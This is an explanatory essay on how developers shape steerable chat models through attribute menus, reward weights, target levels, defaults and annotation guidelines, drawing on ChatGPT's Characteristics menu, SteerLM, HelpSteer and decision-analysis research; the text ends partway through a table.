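# How developers keep power over steerable AI through attribute menus and default settings

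## What users set and what developers set in a steerable model

A steerable model is one whose behaviour a user can adjust at the time of use, without retraining it. Most people encounter this as a short menu of style settings in a chatbot, such as the Characteristics menu in ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists four entries: Warm, Enthusiastic, Headers and lists, and Emojis. Each can be set to More, Default or Less, and every user starts at Default. Setting Warm to More makes the tone "more sincere and kind", while Less makes it more emotionally neutral without changing the response's length or completeness. In OpenAI's example, a request for job-interview tips gets "You've got this" at More and "Preparation should include company research" at Less.

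Warmth here is an attribute, a named quality of a response that a developer can score and a user can adjust. The set of attributes on offer is the attribute menu, and OpenAI has already revised this one. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the company announced an experiment in which some users could tune how concise, warm or scannable the replies were, and how often they contained emojis. The menu that went live on 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025), had the present four entries. Enthusiasm had come in and concision had gone. OpenAI's help page still mentions brevity among the things Characteristics can change, but the list has no entry for it. A user who wants shorter answers has to write an instruction or pick Efficient, one of several ready-made personalities in a separate menu. (A change of personality, OpenAI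 adds, alters neither what ChatGPT can do nor the safety rules it follows.)

Research designers publish how their systems work, so those systems are the first place to check how much a user decides by moving one of these controls and how much the developer had already decided.

### Weights

Developers shape how most chatbots respond through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and engineers use those comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores the preferred responses higher. Then they train the chatbot to write responses that score well. A single reward model combines everything people liked about a response into one number, and He, Yang and colleagues point out in *One Model for All* (2026) that this commits the chatbot to a single "developer-chosen average preference".

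A steerable design splits that number up. It has one reward model for each attribute and a weight for each, and it adds the weighted scores together. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, give the usual form:

R_w(x, y) = Σ_k w_k · r_k(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is a candidate response, and r_k(x, y) is the score the k-th reward model gives the response on its attribute. The weight w_k sets how much that score counts. Weights cannot be negative and they add up to one, so a user who raises one lowers the rest. The weighted total, R_w, ranks responses for a user with those weights.

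Suppose there are two possible answers to a question about resetting a router. The chatty one scores 0.9 on warmth and 0.2 on brevity, and the curt one scores 0.3 and 0.8. If a user sets the weights to 0.7 for warmth and 0.3 for brevity, the weighted totals are 0.69 and 0.45, so the chatty answer wins. If the user swaps the weights, the totals are 0.41 and 0.65 and the curt answer wins, which is how user control should work. But if the developer reports brevity on a scale ten times as large, the user's original weights give totals of 1.23 and 2.61, so the curt answer wins even though the user still gives warmth more weight.

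Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, address this problem by rescaling each reward to a common spread across a group of responses to the same prompt before they apply the weights. This makes raw scales matter less, but it is another choice about what counts, because it gives extra influence to an attribute on which the sampled responses hardly differ. In their tests, rescaling improved the range and quality of the available trade-offs on all four models for helpfulness against harmlessness, on two of four for a maths task, and on neither of two for a rewriting task.

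The weighted sum only ranks responses. To get a model that writes good ones, engineers maximise

E[R_w(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The model in training is π_θ, and E is the average over prompts and the responses this model writes. The reference model, π_ref, is usually the same model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and is zero when nothing has changed. β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. Without the penalty, training tends to drift towards strange text that scores well.

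For any fixed set of weights, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(R_w(x, y)/β). The user's weights therefore only scale up or down the probabilities that the reference model already had. Suppose the reference model in the router example gives the chatty answer 20% of the time and the curt one 80%. With the original scores and the same weight of 0.7 on warmth in both cases, the chatty answer rises to about 73% when β is 0.1 but only to 24% when β is 1. If the reference model gives a response no probability at all, no setting will produce it.

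In this plain version, w is a constant that engineers fix before training, so a second set of weights requires a second training run. Newer designs make w an input instead. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write it into the prompt as ordinary text ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), vary the percentages throughout training, and reward each response according to the percentages in its prompt. Karouzos and Aletras freeze the base model and train one small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each objective. The user's weights then set the proportions in which the adapters are mixed. Both designs use the reward models only during training, and the user's weights select from the behaviours that training has already produced.

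The developer also decides which attribute weights to train on, a choice few users would think to ask about. Lee and colleagues found that training on fairly balanced weights was enough when the trade-off was between harmlessness and helpfulness. When it was between humour and helpfulness, the range of results collapsed under the same training schedule, and training near the extremes restored it. Their remedy is to select, during training, the weights on which the model currently performs worst.

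A user who sets a weight is also stating a priority, with no guarantee of a particular result. Karouzos and Aletras show one model's answers to a question about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined to answer. With the weight split evenly between harmlessness and helpfulness, it explained how sellers use scarcity and warned against fake countdown timers. With all the weight on helpfulness, it described price anchoring and added an ethical caveat. The answers scored 10.6, 5.8 and 7.8 for harmlessness, so the score rose when the weight on harmlessness dropped from half to zero. This is only one prompt, and the averages over the whole test set mostly moved as requested.

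### Target levels

The other main design lets the user request an attribute level directly. *SteerLM* (2023), by Dong, Wang and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia, set out a method that others have since followed. The team began with Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations in which people had scored each response on 13 attributes. They kept seven: quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humour and inappropriateness.

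The developers first trained an attribute predictor, a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score from 0 to 9 on each attribute, as a line of text such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". They then ran the predictor over their training conversations, including a large dataset that had no human scores of this kind. Next, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on those conversations, with the scores attached to each response, so that it learned what kind of response goes with which scores. They kept bad responses in the data because a model can also learn from them what a low score looks like. Finally, they had the new model write responses with quality set to 9, scored these with the predictor, and trained the model again on the scored responses.

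Someone types in the scores they want at the time of use. The finished model told a joke on request when humour was set to 9, but replied that it didn't know any when humour was set to 6 or below.

The developer's influence here lies in the labels, since there is no weighted sum and no β. Dong and colleagues got better results when they replaced the human scores with the predictor's. On 80 test prompts graded by GPT-4, the switch added 4.6 percentage points to the model's score relative to ChatGPT 3.5. They credit the predictor with smoothing out careless and inconsistent ratings, which is plausible. With the switch, a user who asks for humour at 9 is asking for whatever the predictor would score as a 9.

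The model may also fail to match the requested scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a later paper in the same line of work, notes that the original method does not explicitly enforce them. To address this, SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses from the trained model and trains it further towards the mix of responses that the predictor's scores would imply. The original method is still a standard point of comparison. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses it as a baseline, with a list of attributes and levels in front of each question.

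Weights and target levels are easy to confuse because users see both as a number beside a word. A humour weight of zero means that humour does not count either way, so the response may still be funny, whereas a humour target of zero is a request for no humour. Because targets, unlike weights, do not compete with one another, a user can ask for the top score on everything, even if no response could satisfy that combination. Targets also need a scale that somebody has fixed beforehand, as Lee and colleagues observe. The system built by He and colleagues deliberately combines weights and targets, using one set of numbers both as the weights in the sum and as the values that the average rewards should match.

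### What vendors publish about product menus

A product menu need not work in either of these ways. Choosing More may set a weight, set a target level, add a hidden sentence to the prompt, or do some mixture of these, and vendors seldom say which. OpenAI describes how each setting should sound but not how it works. Some of the descriptions read like instructions to a model ("don't use emojis in informational responses"), which suggests hidden prompt text. *Shaping your agent's personality*, an OpenAI guide for programmers, recommends written instructions for getting something similar to ChatGPT's presets, which hints that the menu works the same way but doesn't confirm it.

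OpenAI has published one fuller account, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), to explain why its models were using so many goblin metaphors. It traced the habit to Nerdy, a ChatGPT personality that OpenAI withdrew in March 2026. Nerdy had a hidden prompt asking for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and its own reward signal. OpenAI applied that signal in training only when the prompt was present, but the habit later appeared without the prompt. So at least one option in a mass-market menu combined hidden text with reward training. OpenAI has not said whether it made Warm or Enthusiastic in a similar way.

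Even if More is only a sentence in a prompt, someone at the company wrote it, chose how strongly to word it, and trained the model that follows it. In that case, the developer uses wording to make the decisions that a weight-based system encodes in r_k and β.

### Who sets what

| Decision | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or target levels | User | 80% harmless and 20% helpful; humour at 9; Warm on More |
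| Number of attributes | Developer | Seven of 13 for Dong and colleagues; four in ChatGPT |
| Scoring of each attribute | Developer | A reward model or attribute predictor, trained on people's ratings |
| Scale | Developer | 0 to 9 in SteerLM; three positions in ChatGPT |
| Permitted range | Developer | Karouzos and Aletras advise testing the settings for harmful outputs and restricting them where needed |
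| Reference model and β | Developer | The frozen starting model, with a penalty for moving away from it |
| Settings to practise on in training | Developer | Balanced or extreme weights |
| Default | Developer | Every ChatGPT characteristic starts at Default |

"Developer" can mean the company that trains a model or the company that runs a service using it. Nvidia released a version of SteerLM for anyone to download, and whoever runs it can set any attribute scores they like, including high toxicity. Dong and colleagues recognized that risk and suggested that a service could let its users adjust only some of the attributes unless they showed an acceptable reason to adjust more. The company running the service would then choose which attributes users could adjust, from those that the company that trained the model had made adjustable.

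The default is the easiest of these decisions to overlook, because a model with adjustable attributes has to run at some setting even when nobody has chosen one. Dong and colleagues fixed quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0 for their main tests. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used a scale from 0 to 4 and set every attribute except creativity, humour and toxicity to 4, so verbosity and complexity were at the maximum. Raising verbosity from low to high increased the mean response length from 422 characters to 1,125, and at the standard settings it was 1,193. A person who used that model without changing the settings would have got long answers, and would have had no particular reason to think of length as a setting.

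A default can also vary from one prompt to the next. Liu and colleagues train a small add-on model that picks the weights for each prompt when the user gives none. It learns them from the scores of responses that people preferred in earlier comparisons, so the default weights reflect those people's tastes. ChatGPT's default can change when OpenAI releases a new model. OpenAI described GPT‑5.1 Instant, the most used ChatGPT model when it came out in November 2025, as "warmer by default" than its predecessor. The menu's More and Less options are relative to the default, which OpenAI can change without changing the menu's wording.

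### The relocation argument

A common complaint about AI systems is that a few companies decide what values they have. Letting users decide looks like a good reply, and OpenAI itself proposed in 2023 that people should be able to customise their assistants within broad limits. The relocation argument is that user control does not settle the matter, because it moves the decision about values to whoever designs the controls. In steps:

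1. A user's setting can change a response only along the attributes that the developer has put on the menu.
2. What a setting means depends on how the developer has defined, named and scored the attribute.
3. The developer determines how far each setting can move a response, and the developer's training determines what else moves with it.
4. Most users leave most settings alone, so the developer's default decides what they get.
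5. Users have no other route, such as plain instructions or a rival product, that gives back much of what the menu withholds.
6. Whoever decides the menu, the meanings, the reach and the defaults largely decides which values the system's responses express.

A menu of user controls moves the decision about an AI system's values to the menu's designer rather than to users.

In their weak form, the claims that developers set the menu, the meanings and the reach are close to truisms, because someone other than the user has to choose the attributes, the reward models and β. These claims alone don't show that developers keep much power, since users can still choose among the options, as diners do from a restaurant's menu. That conclusion requires the developer's choices to make a large difference to what people get, which has to be measured.

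The claim about defaults is more about people than about models, and it depends on keep rates, the share of people who leave a default unchanged. For chatbots, the claim that users have no other way to steer the model looks the most open to challenge of the six, because anyone can type "be brief". OpenAI also says that instructions during a conversation can adjust or obscure a chosen personality.

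Measurement can't settle whether a user who adjusts a control is also setting one of the model's values. Emoji frequency is hardly a value, the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness plainly is, and warmth falls somewhere in between, depending on what a warmer model does when the user is wrong.

A menu gives users more say than a fixed model does, even if every premise of the argument is true. A developer who ships a fixed model picks one set of weights for everybody, while a developer who offers a menu picks a range and lets each user pick a point inside it. A defender of the argument therefore has to show either that the developer still has the larger share of control, or that the words "user control" make the developer's share harder to notice.

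## Choosing which attributes users can adjust

Before a user can set anything, the developer has to decide which attributes go on the menu. Political scientists and sociologists argued about a similar kind of power in the 1950s and 1960s while studying who ran American cities. The sociologists usually found that a small elite was in charge, while the political scientists usually found that many groups shared power. Robert Dahl, a political scientist, checked whose preferences prevailed in each of the main controversies in New Haven, Connecticut. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that the city had no ruling elite.

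Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this method detects only open disputes. Someone can also exercise power by upholding values and procedures that "keep certain issues out of the public domain". In one of Dahl's own cases, New Haven's mayor worked with a citizens' commission that never vetoed his proposals, which Dahl took as evidence that the commission had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission could just as well have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike. They added that people who dominate in this way may not know it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them.

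The political theorist Steven Lukes later treated winning open conflicts and controlling what gets decided as two dimensions of power. He added a third, which is shaping what people want so that no conflict arises. A ChatGPT user who sets Warm to Less and gets a cooler reply has won in the first dimension. A user who wants the model to argue back more often has no setting for that, which is an example of the second. If a menu of tone settings led people to think that tone was the only thing about an AI system that could be different, that would be an example of the third, which is much harder to establish than the other two.

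Omitting a setting is not always an exercise of power over users. For Lukes, power over people means being able to affect their interests for the worse, and a developer who omits a setting that nobody wants harms nobody. Dahl also insisted that nobody could confirm a hidden elite's influence without examining concrete decisions. Decisions are easier to examine in a model than in a city. ChatGPT's four characteristics have three positions each, so a tester could ask the same question under all 81 combinations and see what never changes.

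### When no setting changes the winner

For a model that uses weights, the effect of an omission is easy to calculate. Suppose the developer scores responses on the attributes on the menu and on one more attribute that is not on it:

R_w(x, y) = Σ_k w_k · r_k(x, y) + λ · s(x, y)

Here s(x, y) is the score for the extra attribute and λ is its weight, which the developer fixes. The user controls only the w_k. For two responses, a and b, the gap between their totals is

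Σ_k w_k · [r_k(x, a) − r_k(x, b)] + λ · [s(x, a) − s(x, b)]

If every r_k lies between 0 and 1, each bracket in the first part lies between −1 and 1. The user's weights are never negative and add up to one, so the first part is a weighted average of those brackets and can favour either response by at most 1 point. If λ is 2 and response a leads by 0.6 on the extra attribute, the second part adds 1.2 in a's favour, so a wins at every setting.

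Suppose someone asks for comments on a plan to open a café whose rent is higher than its likely takings. One response praises the plan and the other points out the problem. The model's training rewards agreement with the user, which is not on the menu and has a fixed weight of 2. The praising response scores 0.8 for agreement and the critical one 0.2. The critical response is also very short, so it scores 1 for brevity, while the praising one scores 0. Putting all the user's weight on brevity favors the critical response as much as any setting can, but it still scores lower overall, by 1.4 to 1.6.

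A longer menu would not help this user, because the weights add up to one however many attributes the menu has. Even adding the missing attribute might not be enough. If the developer added candour, scored as the exact opposite of agreement, and the user gave it all the weight, the criticism would total 1.2 and the praise 1.8. The developer would also have to lower λ for the criticism to score higher.

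The threshold is often below 1 in practice, because the user's best option is to put all the weight on the attribute where the losing response leads by the most, and that lead may be small. The curt answer about resetting a router led the chatty one by 0.6 on brevity, so any fixed advantage above 0.6 would keep the chatty answer ahead.

The calculation shows which response scores higher, but a trained model still produces the lower-scoring one some of the time. If the reference model gives the two café responses equal probability, the user who puts all the weight on brevity would get the criticism about 12% of the time when β is 0.1 and about 45% when β is 1. So the settings can change how often this user sees the criticism about the rent, but they can't make it the more common answer.

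A developer can also create a fixed term without choosing any λ. A reference model that favours one response has the same effect as a fixed term equal to β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities it gives the two responses. If the reference model praises the café 80% of the time and criticises it 20% of the time, and β is 1, the term is about 1.4, more than any setting can offset. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding on it or noticing it, and Bachrach and Baratz suspected something similar of some city elites.

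Most users would want some terms to be fixed. If s measures whether a response avoids helping someone make a weapon, the developer has good reason to set λ high and keep it off the menu. Fixed terms are harder to justify where reasonable users disagree.

### How developers have picked their menus

Wang and colleagues explained why they chose the attributes in Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset. They had found that models trained on Open Assistant gave some responses that were factually wrong, incoherent, oversimplified or too long. The four components of helpfulness they chose closely match these faults: correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They thought users needed the first two to trust a response. They included complexity because people tend to trust experts, and verbosity because earlier research had found that raters prefer longer responses. They called the set "not exhaustive".

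About 200 contractors in the United States then helped rate responses on these four attributes and on overall helpfulness. The four attributes accounted for 73% of the variation in the helpfulness ratings. Some of the remaining 27% must be noise, and some presumably reflects qualities the raters valued but the team had not listed. The team added four labels from Open Assistant (quality, humour, toxicity and creativity) to these five, although it had argued that humour and creativity are not essential to helpfulness and sometimes detract from it. It left out violence and inappropriateness, which Dong and colleagues had kept.

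This is a sensible way to fix a model's faults, which was the main aim. Its drawback as a way to decide what users may control is that it starts from the engineers' complaints about the model, which may differ from the users'.

OpenAI has explained less about its choice of ChatGPT's four adjustable characteristics. Two concern tone and two concern formatting, and the help page presents them as a way to keep the same capabilities but "adjust the vibe". Users can't use the menu to adjust how readily the model disagrees with them, where it stands on political questions, how cautious its medical advice is or when it refuses a request. They can ask for some of these changes in writing, but they have to think of them on their own.

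The model still has to behave in some way on these matters. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that many language models of the time leaned towards the perspectives of male, White, American, liberal and wealthy people. Newer models may lean differently, but a developer who omits a political setting leaves any existing lean in place.

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a model can serve people with different values: it can present every reasonable answer, give each answer as often as some population would, or be steered to reflect particular attributes. They call a model steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes A if, for a question x and an attribute a in A, its response faithfully reflects a. The set can include cultures, particular values and schools of political thought, so the idea covers much more than tone. But the definition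 takes A as given. A model that followed ChatGPT's four settings perfectly would be steerably pluralistic with respect to those four, even if users couldn't steer it on anything else.

They acknowledge that somebody has to decide which attributes are acceptable, and that the selection may involve "subjectivity or arbitrariness". They favour letting users steer towards many attributes "within an acceptable range", and call for more debate about where the range should end. They also mention that many philosophers think some values cannot be traded off against each other. On that view, even a very long menu of weights is inadequate, because every position on it is a trade-off.

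In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) are more specific about what users should be able to change. They distinguish between which aspects of a model's behaviour to personalise and how far to personalise them. Users could have complete freedom over tone and style, which are useful to adjust and carry few risks. A rude or sarcastic model may be acceptable, for example, even though a racist one is not. They suggest that it may also be appropriate for a model's political views to vary within the limits of liberal democratic values. Every model might have to meet a minimum standard on matters such as threats of violence and child abuse.

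By this standard, OpenAI's menu offers only relatively safe attributes. Kirk and colleagues worry that models fitted to each user's views would deepen polarisation, which harms people other than the user. That is a respectable reason to keep political stance off the menu, but not to leave out a setting for more disagreement, since a user who chooses it is asking for less of an echo chamber. Only a setting for less disagreement would raise the same worry.

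Kirk and colleagues also propose three tiers of authority. The first contains restrictions required by law, which the company providing the model must build in. The second contains further rules that the provider, or the company running the application, may add. Users decide whatever remains, and no one can override a higher tier. Kirk and colleagues count it as a benefit of personalisation that technology companies and their raters no longer decide which values come first. Yet the second tier gives companies much of that power back, and the paper leaves open what principles should guide the rules they add.

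### How a menu affects the choices people make from it

How a developer divides a menu into attributes can also affect the weights that people choose. If a menu offers warmth and brevity, a user who weights everything equally gives each attribute 1/2. If the developer replaces warmth with empathy and encouragement, the same user gives each of the three attributes 1/3, so warmth in the broad sense now has 2/3.

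Splitting warmth into empathy and encouragement can change which router answer wins, even if the user still weights every attribute equally. The chatty answer scored 0.9 for warmth and 0.2 for brevity, and the curt one scored 0.3 and 0.8, so they tie at 0.55 before the split. If each answer scores the same on empathy and encouragement as it did on warmth, the chatty answer wins after the split by 0.67 to 0.47. Had the developer split brevity in two instead, the curt answer would have won by 0.63 to 0.43.

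There is evidence that people lean towards weighting attributes equally, though most do not weight them exactly equally. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to assign weights in decision problems with three objectives, which were described using three, four, five or six attributes. Participants gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This happened with several ways of asking for weights, though the effect was somewhat weaker when weights were inferred from people's judgements of whole options. The researchers suggest that describing an objective in more detail makes it more noticeable and easier to call to mind. Decision analysts call this effect the splitting bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting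 Biases* models it as people starting from equal weights and adjusting too little.

Averages in such experiments can hide differences between individuals. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averaging over many people tends to produce even weights whether or not any individual weights evenly. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, describes a group whose average weight for one objective rose from about a half to 0.64 when that objective was described in more detail than its rival, while one member's weight rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. In the same experiment, splitting an attribute raised its weight for some individuals and lowered it for others. So a developer who splits warmth in two can expect to raise the average weight users give it, but can't be confident of the effect on any particular user.

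Pöyhönen attributes much of the trouble to people's tendency to give numbers that reflect the order of their priorities but little of their strength. Someone told to start from 10 for the least important of four attributes might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70, while the same person, told to start from 100 for the most important, might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. The top attribute gets half of the total weight in the first set and 29% in the second. A developer who chooses where a slider starts could influence users' answers in a similar way. Pöyhönen found, in small groups, that teaching people about the method reduced the biases, but *Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015) lists equal weighting among those that are hard to correct.

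Similar effects appear when people have money at stake. In *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, Guhling and Römeis (2026) had people choose between gambles online for real payments. When the researchers split one possible event into two, the share of people choosing the option that did better in that event rose by about 19.5 percentage points. Further splits added less.

The largest body of evidence comes from 401(k) plans, the American workplace pensions in which employees divide their contributions among funds that the employer has selected. Thaler and Benartzi (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, found that some people simply divide their money evenly across whatever funds are on offer. A plan with mostly stock funds would then lead those people to hold mostly stocks. The business school's summary, Chicago Booth's *Getting the Right Asset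 Allocation Mix*, gives the figures for 170 plans with about $50 billion in assets, sorted into three equal groups:

| Group of plans | Stock funds as a share of the options | Money held in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 37% | 49% |
| Medium | 65% | 60% |
| High | 81% | 64% |

The researchers calculated that a rational investor would have moved only from 50% to 53% in stocks as the share of stock funds rose from 33% to 87%. But employers with adventurous staff may offer more stock funds, so the staff's tastes could explain both the funds offered and the amount invested in stocks. To address this, the researchers examined a company that had changed its list of funds twice. Employees there put more into stocks after the company added stock funds, and more again after it removed a bond fund. This fits the researchers' account, but the evidence comes from only one company.

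Huberman and Jiang (2006), in *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, found that the menu had much less influence in the records of over half a million savers in more than 600 plans. Savers typically used three or four funds, whether the plan offered 4 or 59, and the share they put into stock funds did not depend much on how many of the options were stock funds. They did tend to divide their money evenly among the funds they picked. Brown, Liang and Weisbenner (2007), in *Individual Account Investment Options and Portfolio Choice*, found that the mix of options significantly affects how employees' money is spread in total. The size of the effect is therefore in dispute. If people pick a few options and then divide evenly among them, the menu should matter most when it is short enough for people to use all of it, and the menus on steerable models are short.

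None of these studies involved the settings of an AI model, so applying them there is an inference. The inference is fairly direct for designs that use weights, because decision analysts also add up scores with weights that sum to one. It is weaker for ChatGPT, where users don't divide a fixed total among the four characteristics and can set them all to More. At most, the extra detail there might draw more attention to some qualities than to others.

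### Why menus are short

Developers can fairly reply that every menu has to omit something, since each adjustable quality needs ratings, training and testing. Long menus also have drawbacks for users. *How Much Choice is Too Much?* (Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang, 2004) studied pension plans run by Vanguard and found that employees were less likely to join a plan if it offered more funds. PLANSPONSOR's *Participants Stick with a Few Funds* quotes a related observation by Huberman and Jiang: "When more funds are offered, more funds go almost unused." Users of a chatbot with sixty sliders would probably ignore most of them.

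Keeping the menu short is a good reason not to include every attribute, and it explains why ChatGPT has about four adjustable characteristics. It doesn't explain why users can adjust emojis but not readiness to disagree, since OpenAI could swap the two without making the menu any longer.

Developers have a stronger defence in Huberman and Jiang's main finding, which suggests that people get roughly what they want from very different menus. But the finding concerns the proportion of stock funds in a plan, and an employee needs only one stock fund to hold as much stock as they like. A user whose menu has no entry for disagreement is more like an employee whose plan has no stock fund.

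## Defining and naming the attributes

An attribute on a menu needs a name and a definition, but users mostly see only the name. In systems built like SteerLM, developers write the definition into a guideline, annotators use it to score responses, and the predictor and the steerable model then learn from the scores. The complexity attribute in the HelpSteer dataset is a good example because the dataset's developers published nearly all of these steps.

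### Three meanings of "complexity"

In the main text of the HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues define complexity as "intellectual depth". A response is basic if anyone with a working command of the language could have written it, and complex if writing it took deep expertise. They gave their annotators guidelines with a different definition, in which a simple response uses vocabulary and sentence structure that children can understand, and a complex one uses "sophisticated language with enhanced vocabulary". The guidelines mention experts as people who would use such language, but only the descriptions of the top two scores refer to who could have written the text. A 4, for instance, is for text that an expert could have written, such as the professional language of a lawyer or doctor.

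To test the finished model, the team used the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the American school grade that a text suits:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula takes no account of meaning. Three made-up sentences show how easily it comes apart from the two written definitions:

| Sentence | Expertise behind it | Vocabulary | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
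| A clock runs slow when it moves fast. | Physics | Simple | −0.7 |
| Refrigeration considerably prolongs the edibility of strawberries. | None | Elevated | 24.2 |
| The tort claim is moot since the writ was void. | Law | Professional | 0.1 |

A user who raises complexity could therefore get deeper content, fancier vocabulary or just longer words and sentences. Fancier vocabulary is the most likely result, because the predictor learns from the annotators' scores. Deeper content may come with it, since experts tend to use technical language for technical subjects. When asked what gravity is, the model described a force that pulls things together at low complexity and mentioned the curvature of spacetime at high complexity. But a model that had learned only to use longer words and sentences would have passed the same test, in which raising complexity increased the grade level by less than one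 school year.

The grade was misleading in one of the team's own experiments. When the team trained a version without the correctness scores, the grade of the answers rose from 8.7 to 9.0, while the score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.561 to 0.547. Both changes are small, but Wang and colleagues took them as a warning that training could produce answers that sound complex but have little basis in fact.

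The meanings of other attributes also changed between annotation and testing. Annotators judged verbosity against what the prompt called for, so two responses of the same length could get different scores, but the test of the finished model counted characters. Annotators judged coherence by clarity and consistency, while the test used perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text.

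Even the published definition of complexity varies between NVIDIA's documents. *Announcing HelpSteer*, a blog post for developers, defines it as the sophistication of vocabulary and sentence structure. *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*, the page for a later scoring model, returns to intellectual depth, although the annotators for that model rated responses under the heading "Simple vs. Complex Language". *Using Reward Models*, from the developer documentation, gives only the names of the five scores.

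### How well the annotators agreed

Annotators also help define an attribute, because they decide how the guideline applies to real text. For HelpSteer, about 200 American contractors took a training course and a test on 35 sample responses. Only one person then scored each response, so there was no way to tell whether a second annotator would have agreed. HelpSteer2 used a pool of about 1,000 annotators, again all in the United States, and at least three of them scored each response.

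The team measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's κ (kappa), which compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² · O_ij] / [Σ (i − j)² · E_ij]

O_ij is the share of responses to which one annotator gave score i and another gave score j. E_ij is the share expected if each annotator kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. Both sums run over all pairs of scores. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

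Squaring the gap makes large disagreements count far more than small ones. Suppose one annotator scores four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives the same scores except for a 3 on the last. Kappa is 0.875. If the second annotator gives the last response a 2 instead, kappa falls to 0.5.

| Value of κ | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
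| At first | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 | 0.465 | 0.472 |
| After improvements | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 | 0.706 | 0.715 |
| In the final dataset | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 | 0.791 | 0.793 |

Agreement on coherence more than doubled after the team and its contractor, Scale AI, clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as whether to consider earlier turns of the conversation when rating coherence. The increase can't be attributed to the clearer guidelines alone, because the same round of improvements included keeping only the three most similar annotations out of up to five and removing annotators who often disagreed with the others.

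Kappa can also be low because scores bunch together. Most responses in the dataset were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so chance alone would produce little disagreement and each real disagreement lowers kappa more. Judging by the spread of the final scores, a disagreement of a given size lowers kappa nearly four times as much for coherence as for helpfulness. The kappa of 0.427 for complexity means that, even after the filtering, the differences between annotators were large compared with the differences between responses. But complexity scores bunch together too, so this kappa doesn't prove that the annotators had unusually different ideas of complexity.

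### What happens to disagreement

The team and Scale AI left out about half of all the annotations. It makes sense to discard careless work, and the team had early evidence that agreement mattered a great deal for training. But when an attribute is contested, removing disagreement is riskier because it can make a split opinion look unanimous.

Suppose three annotators rate the helpfulness of a long, technical answer at 4, 4 and 1. Under the team's rules, two more annotators rate the answer when scores differ by more than two points, and the dataset keeps only the three most similar scores. If the new annotators give it 4 and 1, the dataset records three 4s, but if they both give it 1, it records three 1s. The annotators would appear unanimous in both cases, although the averages of all five scores would have been 2.8 and 2.2. The dataset also omits the outvoted annotators' other scores, including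 those for complexity and verbosity.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, went back to the individual annotations, including those the dataset's makers had thrown out. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of pairs, leaving aside cases where everyone's preference was slight. In a sample the researchers examined by hand, where a disagreement could have several causes, verbosity contributed to 44% of the disagreements, formatting to 32% and complexity to 10%. Errors in the responses contributed to 24%. So a filter meant to remove noise will also remove differences of taste, which are the reason for offering adjustable settings.

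The researchers also checked what reward models learn from such data. A model trained on the combined scores rated the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on which was better, and nearly as far apart, 1.34 points, when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every annotator's scores did not fix this by itself. Zhang and colleagues had more success when the reward model predicted a spread of scores for each response instead of a single number, which made contested cases easier to detect.

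Filtering can also raise agreement without changing a definition. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published annotators' direct comparisons of pairs of responses. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw comparisons. It rose to 0.843 when the team kept the three most similar judgements on each pair and dropped pairs that still showed wide disagreement, and to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs that averaged to a tie. A high kappa in a finished dataset is therefore weak evidence that annotators understood what they were rating in the same way.

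### The same names in a second dataset

The five attribute names stayed the same from the first HelpSteer dataset to the second, but their correlations with overall helpfulness changed:

| Attribute | Correlation in HelpSteer | Correlation in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.8525 | 0.9430 |
| Coherence | 0.6348 | 0.4979 |
| Complexity | 0.2361 | 0.1805 |
| Verbosity | 0.2555 | 0.0600 |

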